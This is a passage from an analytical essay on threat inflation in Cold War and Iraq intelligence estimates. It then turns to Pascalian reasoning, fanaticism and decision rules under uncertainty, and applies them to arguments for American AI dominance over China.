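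| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, because it would operate most of the American missiles built in response. But its forecasts exceeded those of the other agencies only from 1962 on. The agencies disagreed largely about Soviet intentions. Major General James Walsh, who headed Air Force intelligence, argued that the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority and would not settle for deterring an attack.

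In a later estimate, from 1960, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. That fourfold difference may well reflect the services' interests. But the Army and Navy figure was still about 12 times too high, which suggests that ignorance also contributed to the error. A reader who had lowered the Air Force's estimate to match its rivals' would still have been badly wrong.

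All the agencies based their estimates on a few flight tests and rough guesses about factory capacity. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed.

American analysts had also been reporting how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the public took this as a prediction of how many they would build. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates announced in January 1960 that the estimates now showed how many the Soviets would probably build, senators suspected a trick. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, demanded to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick".

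Better evidence ended the argument. The Air Force had briefed other agencies on a long list of suspected launch sites without giving them the data behind it. Colonel Earl McFarland, an Air Force officer who chaired the joint committee on missiles, made his service hand over the data. His committee's working group examined about 95 sites and confirmed none outside the test range. There could still have been missiles elsewhere, because spy planes had covered only part of the country. But in August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. By September 1961 repeated satellite coverage had led the agencies to cut their estimates drastically.

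John F. Kennedy may have believed in the missile gap when he used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he received a detailed intelligence briefing in the middle of the campaign, but satellite reconnaissance had not yet settled whether the gap existed. In October he was still telling television viewers that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association finds it hard to reach firm conclusions about his motives or the Air Force's, but points out that the Air Force benefited from high estimates and the Democrats from relying on them.

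The CIA also has a reputation to protect, and its draft *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. British analysts saw much the same raw intelligence and came closer on Soviet ICBMs, so the evidence did not make such large American errors inevitable. But the British did poorly on medium-range missiles, so they were not simply better analysts.

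### Proposals to attack while ahead

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Several prominent Americans wanted the country to attack the Soviet Union, or at least be ready to, before its monopoly ended. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, reports that a panel evaluating atomic tests concluded in 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider changing national strategy, and marked the relevant paragraphs in the panel's report when they forwarded it to him.

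In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that America should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if someone gave him the order. The Air Force removed him from his post.

Anderson's service had an obvious interest in preventive war, since it would have done most of the fighting. But the idea also attracted people without that interest. American Heritage's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes John von Neumann, a founder of game theory: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Von Neumann advised the military, but he also had a theoretical argument. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had no military budget to protect. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he wanted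 to prevent war by threatening it under certain conditions.

Von Neumann treated the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting meant striking first rather than racing. He concluded that war was almost certain and that waiting only let the enemy choose the moment. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, points out that advocates of this view recommended attack whether America was ahead or behind, either to use its advantage or because it needed surprise. Evidence about the military balance could therefore hardly change their recommendation.

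Field concludes that history falsified the forecast, which is right if the forecast was that war was nearly certain. If the chance of nuclear war had been 90% in every 20 years, the chance of avoiding it for the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb to the Soviet collapse would have been less than 1%. With a 1% annual risk, however, the chance would have been 66%. The advocates' argument also did not require war to be certain. If a later war would be ten times as destructive as one fought immediately, and an immediate attack would succeed, attacking minimizes expected losses whenever the chance of the later war exceeds 10%. Four decades without nuclear war can't rule out a risk of that size.

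The case for attack was weaker on whether the American lead would bring a quick victory. Even during the four years when only America had atomic weapons, its planners doubted that it could win quickly. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight. Time's *Background For War* (1950) objected that Anderson could not expect to find bombs the Soviets had already hidden, and that the Red Army would overrun Western Europe.

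Similar reasoning appeared in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that the State Department official Paul Nitze drafted in 1950. It estimated that the Soviets would have about 200 atomic bombs by 1954, which was close to later estimates of around 150. It also assumed that the two systems could not live together in peace, and concluded that America had to build overwhelming power and push the Soviets back. Trachtenberg (1999) explains in *Making Grand Strategy* that Washington never carried out that policy. It settled for defending what it had, while Nitze complained that it was not taking his goals seriously enough. Trachtenberg judges that the more restrained course was good enough.

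*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that Washington never seriously considered preventive war, mainly because Americans were morally averse to starting wars. The report from the Joint Chiefs suggests otherwise, and Field writes that both Truman and Eisenhower considered the idea seriously. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs again raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war. That autumn, Eisenhower's government adopted a policy explicitly rejecting the idea.

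### Team B and Iraq

By the mid-1970s, critics were accusing the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let teams of outside experts review the evidence. The best-known team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, deliberately recruited people, including Nitze, who took a darker view of Soviet aims. Nitze and Pipes also helped found a group that campaigned for higher military spending.

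Besides overestimating the number of Backfire bombers, Team B argued that the lack of evidence for a new Soviet way of detecting submarines might mean that the Soviets had already deployed one. Reasoning like this makes a claim impossible to disprove, because finding no evidence counts as support.

Team B had some reason to distrust the CIA. In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that in 42 of 51 forecasts American officials had made after the missile gap, the actual number of Soviet missiles exceeded the high end of the predicted range. Defenders of Team B add that Warsaw Pact plans made public after the Cold War included early use of nuclear weapons, although planning to use them is different from believing one could win an all-out nuclear war.

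American estimates of Iraq's weapons showed the same overcorrection. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program was much larger than American intelligence had known, and few analysts wanted to miss such a program again. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

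Several sources had reasons to exaggerate. The Iraqi exile Ahmed Chalabi, whose organization received American money, wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. An asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, made up claims about Iraqi mobile weapons laboratories and later admitted it. The Bush administration wanted support for a war, and its public statements often left out the analysts' doubts and disagreements. The analysts had less to gain. A presidential commission found in 2005 that political pressure had not changed their conclusions, though it had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

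### Warnings that governments missed

Overestimates are easier to remember because they led to arms programs and a war. But interests and habits can also lead people to overlook or hide a real danger. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, though American officials suspected the real cause.

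The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade the United States to give up its own biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He had a reputational stake in the treaty, much as the Air Force had a financial stake in missiles. In 1992 he led a team to Sverdlovsk that showed the anthrax had come from the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

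Too much suspicion can also do harm. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British officials correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but many Europeans doubted them, some because they remembered Iraq.

### Inflation or caution

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Political scientists have proposed several causes, and most appear in these cases. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder argued that groups that profit from expansion or arms can trade support with one another while everyone else shares the cost. The military's competition for money fits this account. Elections also gave Kennedy a reason to prefer the higher missile estimates.

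*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) emphasizes the role of secrecy before the Iraq war. The administration could publish the intelligence that helped its case and keep the rest classified, so critics could not correct the record in time.

Some specialists reply that historians too easily mistake caution for exaggeration. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence at Columbia University, argued that analysts in 2002 had good reason to believe Iraq was hiding weapons, given its past behavior, but he faulted them for not making clear how little direct evidence they had.

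A calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose ignoring a real threat does nine times as much harm as preparing for one that doesn't exist. A government should then prepare whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 10%. If it prepared only for threats with about that probability, around nine in ten would turn out to be false even if nobody had exaggerated, so a long list of false alarms doesn't prove bias.

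The calculation justifies preparing for a 10% danger, but not describing it as a fact. Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", which called for the government to respond to a 1% chance as if it were a certainty, makes it very easy to go from one to the other. The best evidence that a speaker inflated a threat is a gap between what the speaker knew and how confident the speaker sounded, which is usually impossible to see until someone releases the records.

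### What carries over to AI

The historical cases don't justify reducing AI risk estimates by any standard factor. The overestimates range from a factor of 2 to more than 100, and eight cases are too few to average. Historians have also studied the famous failures far more than the routine estimates that proved right, so the share of wrong estimates in the table is a poor guide to how often interested experts are wrong.

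The kinds of mistakes in these estimates are more useful to know than their average size. Several of the worst came from claims about what a rival wanted. The Air Force assumed that the Soviets were seeking decisive superiority, and then expected them to build enough missiles to achieve it. Some American executives now make a similar assumption, that China is racing for complete control through AI. People also took claims about what a rival could do as claims about what it would do, and they could misread Amodei's warning about AI swarms in the same way.

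Rivals' own statements can also mislead. Khrushchev gained by making his missile force look larger than it was. Chinese companies that want investors have a similar incentive to overstate their AI capabilities today, though their government has an incentive to understate them. Satellites can find large data centers, as they once found launch sites, but they can't show what the computers inside are training.

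Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and fears that China may act first to escape that lead. The comparison helps explain how a rival might feel about falling behind, but it is less helpful on what the leader can do. A lead of several months over a competitor with similar technology is much weaker than a monopoly, and even the atomic monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

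AI developers also differ from most of the people in these cases because they build the technology they warn about. The Air Force could exaggerate the number of Soviet missiles, but it had no part in building them. The closest precedent is the physicists who warned about an atomic bomb and then built one. Like those physicists, AI developers know the technology much better than they know their rivals.

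Laboratories' warnings will be hard to judge even in hindsight, because laboratories also affect the outcomes they predict. If a laboratory predicts a disaster and then improves its safeguards, the disaster may not happen because the warning was taken seriously. If it uses the warning to justify building faster, it may help cause the disaster. In either case, whether the prediction came true would be a poor measure of how much anyone should have trusted the laboratory.

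## Enormous stakes and small probabilities

An advocate of dominance can still argue that the stakes are too high for precision to matter, even when neither an estimate's source nor the record of similar estimates shows how far to trust it. This kind of argument goes back to the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. A believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if not. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the exact probability that God exists doesn't matter.

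The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed that the problem can arise without infinite payoffs. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal’s mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the mugger will keep any such promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over.

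Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a better answer. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise is worth no more than a small one. The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI. China might overtake America in AI without ruling the world forever, so permanent Chinese rule is less likely than a Chinese lead, and predicting it requires more evidence.

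In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize can outweigh any improbability. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it roughly as the claim that, for any probability $p$ above zero and any finite value $v$, there is some finite value $V$ such that a chance $p$ of getting $V$, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting $v$ for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because any $V$ greater than $v/p$ is enough.

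### What the arithmetic permits

In 2013 Bostrom estimated that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, at least $10^{16}$ people would live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-9} = 10^7$$

lives in expectation, or ten million. A leader who followed this arithmetic wherever it led would accept a war with 16.6 million battle deaths, the toll Clauset used for a war as deadly as the Second World War, to make extinction two in a billion less likely. Nobody could detect a change that small, so a leader convinced that dominance protects humanity could excuse almost any harm to people alive today. Bostrom was arguing for reducing extinction risk, not for starting wars, and many people who accept his figures hold that some acts are wrong however many lives they save.

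The result also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. The philosopher Petra Kosonen's estimates assume a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years. The last column follows from her population figures, as given in *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

| Humanity survives for | Future lives | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-billion cut in risk |
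|---|---|---|
| 87,000 years | 12 trillion | 12,000 |
| 1 million years | 140 trillion | 140,000 |
| 1 billion years | 140,000 trillion | 140 million |

The same tiny change in risk is worth about 12,000 times as much in the last row as in the first. Someone who wants to justify a sacrifice can therefore do so by assuming a longer future, without any new evidence about AI or China.

### Three complaints about Pascalian arguments

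Critics who call an argument Pascalian may mean that its probability is tiny, that nobody has good evidence for the probability, or that the speaker treats the stakes as decisive. These complaints need different answers. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low probabilities from poorly supported ones. Astronomers can give good reasons for a one-in-a-million chance of an asteroid strike, while someone can claim a 30% chance of Chinese world rule without any evidence.

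Few of the best-known statements in favor of AI dominance rely on a tiny probability. The other two complaints fit them better.

| Statement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Altman (2017): China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Evidence for the claim |
| Amodei (2026): a leading China could "militarily dominate democracies" | Evidence about how large a lead this would take |
| Karp: either America will own AI, or China and Russia will | Outcomes in which nobody owns it |
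| Trump (2026): "whoever wins AI wins" | What the race would cost, and what a slower pace would prevent |

Altman and Amodei made claims that evidence could support or refute. Trump's remark is different because he made it in reply to a call for slower progress. Even if the winner takes everything, that doesn't show how much of its lead America would lose, or how much danger it would avoid, by slowing down. The claim that nothing else matters if a rival wins has the same defect. It rules out any comparison with war or AI catastrophe, although either could be as bad as losing.

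#### The one percent doctrine

Cheney turned this way of thinking into policy with his "one percent doctrine" of responding to a 1% chance as if it were a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) dates it to November 2001, when Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden and might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon.

A 1% chance of a nuclear attack is not tiny and deserves a serious but proportionate response. If an attack would kill a million people, a 1% chance of one means 10,000 expected deaths. A response that removed the whole danger would be worthwhile if it caused fewer than 10,000 deaths. A government that treated the attack as certain would accept up to a million deaths to prevent it, 100 times that limit. Someone who maximizes expected value should therefore reject the doctrine too.

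The doctrine also requires contradictory actions when there are two dangers. Suppose restraint has at least a 1% chance of letting China dominate the world, and racing has at least a 1% chance of causing an AI catastrophe. A government that treats both dangers as certain must both race and refrain from racing. In practice, it will apply the doctrine only to the danger it already fears most, as the Bush administration did when it gave more weight to Iraq's supposed weapons than to the dangers of an invasion.

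### The chance of making a difference

People accused of Pascalian reasoning about AI often reply that the risk is not small. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that, when asked, people who work on AI safety put the chance of human extinction within ten years at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. None of them gave a figure like one in a sextillion and then appealed to the vast number of future lives. The essay's own estimate is about 1%, which is also an ordinary probability, roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail. The medians in surveys of AI researchers are ordinary percentages too.

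These figures are evidence against the view that the danger itself is tiny. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that whether an argument is Pascalian depends on the chance that one's own act averts the disaster. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands on heads or to hell if it lands on tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heads in exchange for your wallet. If you doubted him, it would be absurd for him to reply that the chance of hell is 50%, because he is almost certainly lying and the chance that paying him changes the result is still minute.

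The same is true of dominance. If dominance would reduce a 50% risk of AI catastrophe only to 49.9999999%, its benefit is a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing catastrophe, and the high initial risk doesn't increase that chance.

Thornley thinks that many people have a realistic chance of helping to avert an AI disaster, partly because almost anyone is only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of a laboratory. The American government has far more influence than most people. Its choice between dominance and restraint could plausibly raise or lower the risk by a percentage point or more, so it is not a Pascalian gamble.

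The charge of Pascalian reasoning is more serious for the smaller measures that companies justify by pointing to the race. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a looser copyright rule for training data determines which country leads in AI, and that which country leads changes the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. The rule then changes the risk by 1 in 20,000. With enough lives at stake, even so small a change could matter a great deal. But the same lives are at stake in every other measure that affects this risk, including stricter safety tests, so the number of lives is not a reason to choose one measure over another.

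Even careful estimates of such effects rely heavily on guesswork. Kosonen calculates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. She assumes that the risk over the next century is 0.1% and that the money would remove a hundredth of it. Both assumptions are meant to be cautious, but nobody has measured what fraction of the risk a billion dollars would remove.

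#### Small risks in ordinary life

People often act on small probabilities. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airlines train every pilot to handle a failure. Astronomers look for asteroids that could destroy civilization, although the chance of such an impact is at most about one in a million per century. Few people think these precautions are fanatical.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible, because small risks add up over a lifetime of journeys, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. Seatbelts and pilot training are also cheap, have long safety records, and rarely cause the deaths they are meant to prevent. A bid for AI dominance would be expensive, has no such record, and might itself cause a catastrophe or a war.

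Ignoring small chances can also be disastrous when many people do it. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. A million systems with independent 1 in 100,000 chances would almost certainly save the planet if all were used. But if every operator ignored the tiny chance that their own system would make the difference, the asteroid would hit. Kosonen concludes that people should consider what their group can achieve together. A commenter on the summary of her paper objected that nobody chooses what the whole group does, so it is unclear why the group's chance of success should guide one person's decision.

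The objection has less force for a government, which can require many companies to act together. Kosonen's reasoning also applies to harm. If several companies each add only slightly to the pressure to release models too early, each can call its own effect negligible even though together they make the race much more dangerous.

### When the precaution causes the disaster

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is that other gods might also offer infinite rewards. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces this "many-gods objection" to Denis Diderot, the 18th-century French philosopher. If a Muslim and a Christian can both appeal to eternal happiness, that appeal gives no reason to choose one religion over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* includes a stranger possibility, a "perverse master" who punishes people who bet on him and rewards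 those who don't.

The perverse master is far-fetched in religion, but the AI race has a realistic counterpart. An American bid for dominance might provoke the Chinese attack it was meant to deter. Developers rushing to keep a misaligned superintelligence out of Chinese hands might build one themselves. Seeking dominance could therefore lead to the same disaster as not seeking it.

Let $a$ be the chance that dominance prevents a catastrophe that would have happened under restraint, and $b$ the chance that it causes one that restraint would have avoided. If $V$ is the loss from a catastrophe, dominance saves

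$$(a-b)V$$

in expectation, and $a-b$ is the risk difference. If $a$ is 4% and $b$ is 3%, dominance saves 1% of $V$. If $b$ is 5% instead, dominance costs 1% of $V$. Raising $V$ from a billion lives to $10^{16}$ makes the result ten million times larger in both cases, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. Higher stakes are a reason to work harder at finding out whether $a$ or $b$ is larger.

A defender of Pascalian reasoning could reply that $a$ and $b$ are unlikely to be exactly equal. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, a critique of fanaticism, makes a similar point about infinite stakes, calling it "suspiciously convenient" to assume that the probabilities on each side always cancel out exactly. Barrett is right, but this strengthens the case against fanaticism. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, a difference between $a$ and $b$ of one in a billion outweighs ten million lives. Anyone's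 estimates of $a$ and $b$ could easily be off by a percentage point, which is ten million times as large as that difference, so the fanatic would be sacrificing millions of people on the basis of an estimation error.

These errors tend to favor speculative plans. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes the "optimizer's curse", in which the option people choose can look best partly because they have overestimated it. The less evidence there is about an option, the larger the overestimate is likely to be. A government that compares twenty strategies and picks the one with the highest expected value should therefore expect a worse result than estimated, even if nobody has tried to mislead it.

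#### Extinction compared with a rival's rule

Advocates who appeal to all future lives also have to explain why a rival's rule would be comparable to extinction. If China dominated the world, future people would still exist. Let $f$ be the share of the future's value that Chinese rule would destroy. Dominance is then worthwhile, on these two outcomes alone, when

$$f \times (\text{fall in the chance of Chinese rule}) > \text{rise in the chance of extinction}$$

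Suppose American dominance reduces the chance of Chinese rule by 15 percentage points but increases the chance of extinction by two. If $f$ is 10%, the gain is equivalent to 1.5 points of extinction risk, so dominance is worse. If $f$ is 90%, the gain is equivalent to 13.5 points, so dominance is much better. The number of future lives multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out.

An advocate could argue that $f$ is high because a totalitarian state with powerful AI might never fall, and might be so cruel that extinction would be hardly worse. This is a serious argument, but it needs evidence that the rule would be both permanent and terrible. Anthropic's position makes permanence harder to assume, because the company denies that either side will conclusively win. If AI could make a government's rule permanent, it could do the same for an American government or company that abused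 its lead, so the comparison should count this risk on both sides.

### Is fanaticism irrational?

Philosophers have found fanaticism surprisingly hard to reject, even though the mugging makes it look absurd. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years, with a probability only 0.1% lower than before, and keeps making offers of this kind. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives $10^{50{,}000}$ years with a probability below one in $10^{21}$, and dies that night.

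Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must have one of three implications. The first is that the whole series of trades is worth accepting, which they call recklessness and is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second is timidity, meaning that at some point a slightly lower probability isn't worth accepting, however much larger the prize becomes. The third is that transitivity fails, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They find serious problems with both recklessness and timidity, but don't recommend giving up transitivity.

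Wilkinson goes further and defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good is better than a certain small good. He considers someone who rejects this view and cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, but is unsure how good life was in ancient Egypt. He shows that, for some kinds of uncertainty about Egypt, the long shot gives at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a higher chance of reaching some totals. The person then has to prefer the long shot because of their uncertainty about a civilization they can't affect.

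The result gets stranger if historians could remove the uncertainty. The person knows they would go back to judging the long shot no better than the safe option whatever the historians found, but they must prefer the long shot until the research is done. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism, and defends the argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

Fanaticism has serious drawbacks too. In Kosonen (2022), *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Satan offers to flip a coin heavily biased towards tails every fifty years. If it lands on heads, he will create an unimaginably large number of happy planets. If it lands on tails, everyone on Earth suffers terrible pain until the next flip. A fanatic keeps accepting the offer, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

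Barrett adds that, given modest assumptions, fanatics must prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good. They can't be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, so they should devote themselves to pursuing it and would probably give export controls little priority.

#### Limiting value or ignoring tiny chances

One alternative is to put an upper limit on value. If no outcome can be worth more than a billion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of the best possible outcome is worth at most one life, and the mugger can't keep raising his offer. But Kosonen notes in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a very high limit still gives results that seem fanatical. A limit of $10^{16}$ lives, for example, would leave the ten-million-life calculation unchanged.

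Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit on goodness makes the value of helping people depend on irrelevant facts. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the universe might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would have almost no value. They find a limit on badness even less plausible, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

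Another alternative is to ignore tiny probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Kosonen's interview gives three proposals for how small is small enough:

| Who proposed it | Ignore probabilities below | Would this ignore a one-in-a-billion chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (18th century) | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
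| Condorcet (18th century) | 1 in 144,768 | Yes |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | No |

Buffon chose his threshold because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignore. Monton accepts that reasonable people can have different thresholds. Under Monton's own, Pascal could keep his wallet, because a chance of one in 10 quadrillion is low enough to ignore. But one in a billion is above the threshold, so it would not rule out trading ten million lives for a cut of that size in extinction risk.

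The result can also depend on how people divide up the possibilities. If the risk of extinction over a century is 10%, spread evenly, the risk in any particular hour is about one in nine million. Someone who applied Buffon's rule to each hour separately would therefore ignore the entire 10% risk. A more careful version of the rule ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. Kosonen thinks there is a reasonable chance of something even worse than extinction, so extinction usually still counts. But someone who follows this version can end up paying for things they could have kept for free.

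These disputes matter less for AI dominance than they seem to. If dominance changed the risk of catastrophe by several percentage points, the change would be far above even Buffon's threshold, and a fanatic and a critic of fanaticism would both need to know whether dominance raised or lowered the risk. If dominance changed the risk by only one in a billion, they would disagree about whether that mattered, but no evidence about China or AI could establish so small an effect. Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism takes the probabilities as given, so an advocate of dominance who accepted all of it would still have to show that dominance makes catastrophe less likely.

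## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

A government that can't tell whether dominance raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe still has to do something about AI. It could use its best guess as the probability, but many decision theorists think a best guess hides how little support it has. They have developed rules for choosing without one.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A casino takes risks at roulette, while someone who opens an entirely new kind of business faces uncertainty, because no theory or record gives the odds. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years as examples of uncertainty, writing that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for such things.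 The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Keynes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) and thinks AI may raise problems of the same kind.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) describes Ellsberg's best-known example, in which an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You first choose between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. Many people bet on red. You then choose between the same prize for red or yellow and for black or yellow. Many of the same people bet on black or yellow.

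No single probability explains both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think black has less than a one-third chance, but someone who prefers black or yellow to red or yellow must think it has more. People who make both choices are avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know.

A range can represent their ignorance. The chance of black is anywhere from zero to two thirds, and nothing in the evidence favors one value over another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), which argues against ranges, gives a messier example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to say that the next object has exactly a 54% chance of being toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ so much that an honest range might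 have to be very wide.

### Three ways to choose

Let $P$ be the set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, and let $E_p(a)$ be the expected loss from strategy $a$ if the probability $p$ in $P$ is correct.

The worst-case rule comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). It judges each strategy by its worst expected value and picks the strategy whose worst is best. In terms of losses, that means minimizing

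$$\max_{p \in P} E_p(a)$$

This rule reproduces the choices in Ellsberg's example. A bet on red is worth $33 whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black may be worth nothing. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67, while one on red or yellow may be worth only $33.

The regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each strategy with whichever would have been best. It minimizes

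$$\max_{p \in P}\,\big[E_p(a) - \min_b E_p(b)\big]$$

where $b$ runs over all the available strategies. The expression in brackets is the regret, the extra loss from not having chosen the best strategy for that $p$.

Robust decision making is a method rather than a single formula. Lempert and Popper, who helped to develop it at RAND, trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on the end of communism in Eastern Europe. They call a strategy robust if it does a reasonable job compared with the alternatives whatever the future brings. Analysts run each strategy through a large number of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this stress testing. One simple score is the share of futures in which a strategy keeps the loss below some tolerable level $T$:

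$$\frac{\text{number of } p \text{ in } P \text{ with } E_p(a) \le T}{\text{number of } p \text{ in } P}$$

### Two cases

In the invented example, an AI catastrophe had a loss of 100 and domination by a rival had a loss of 40. The expected loss was 26.4 under dominance and 27.0 under restraint. The two cases below replace some of the single probabilities with ranges and leave everything else unchanged.

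In case A, the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 25% under dominance and 5% to 20% under restraint. The other three outcomes add 16.4 to the expected loss under dominance and 12 under restraint, so the worst expected loss is 41.4 for dominance and 32 for restraint.

In case B, the chance of catastrophe is 10% to 20% under dominance and exactly 15% under restraint, but the chance that a rival dominates under restraint is 10% to 50%. The worst expected loss is 36.4 for dominance and 39 for restraint.

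| | A: dominance | A: restraint | B: dominance | B: restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of expected loss | 21.4–41.4 | 17.0–32.0 | 26.4–36.4 | 23.0–39.0 |
| Largest regret | 24.4 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Futures with a loss of 30 or less | 43% | 87% | 36% | 44% |
| Futures with a loss of 35 or less | 68% | 100% | 86% | 75% |

The last two rows assume that the simulated futures are spread evenly over each range.

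Restraint is better on every measure in case A. In case B, the better option depends on the measure. It is dominance under the worst-case rule and restraint under the regret rule. On the robustness score, restraint is better if the highest tolerable loss is 30, and dominance is better if it is 35.

So caution doesn't always favor restraint. Which strategy looks cautious depends on which disaster has the wider range of risk estimates. Someone who fears an uncontrolled AI and someone who fears China can both sincerely apply the same worst-case rule and reach opposite conclusions.

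They also can't prove each other wrong. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. In both cases each strategy is better under some of the probabilities, so neither is objectively rational. A government that follows the worst-case rule can defend its policy, but it can't expect a less pessimistic critic to adopt it.

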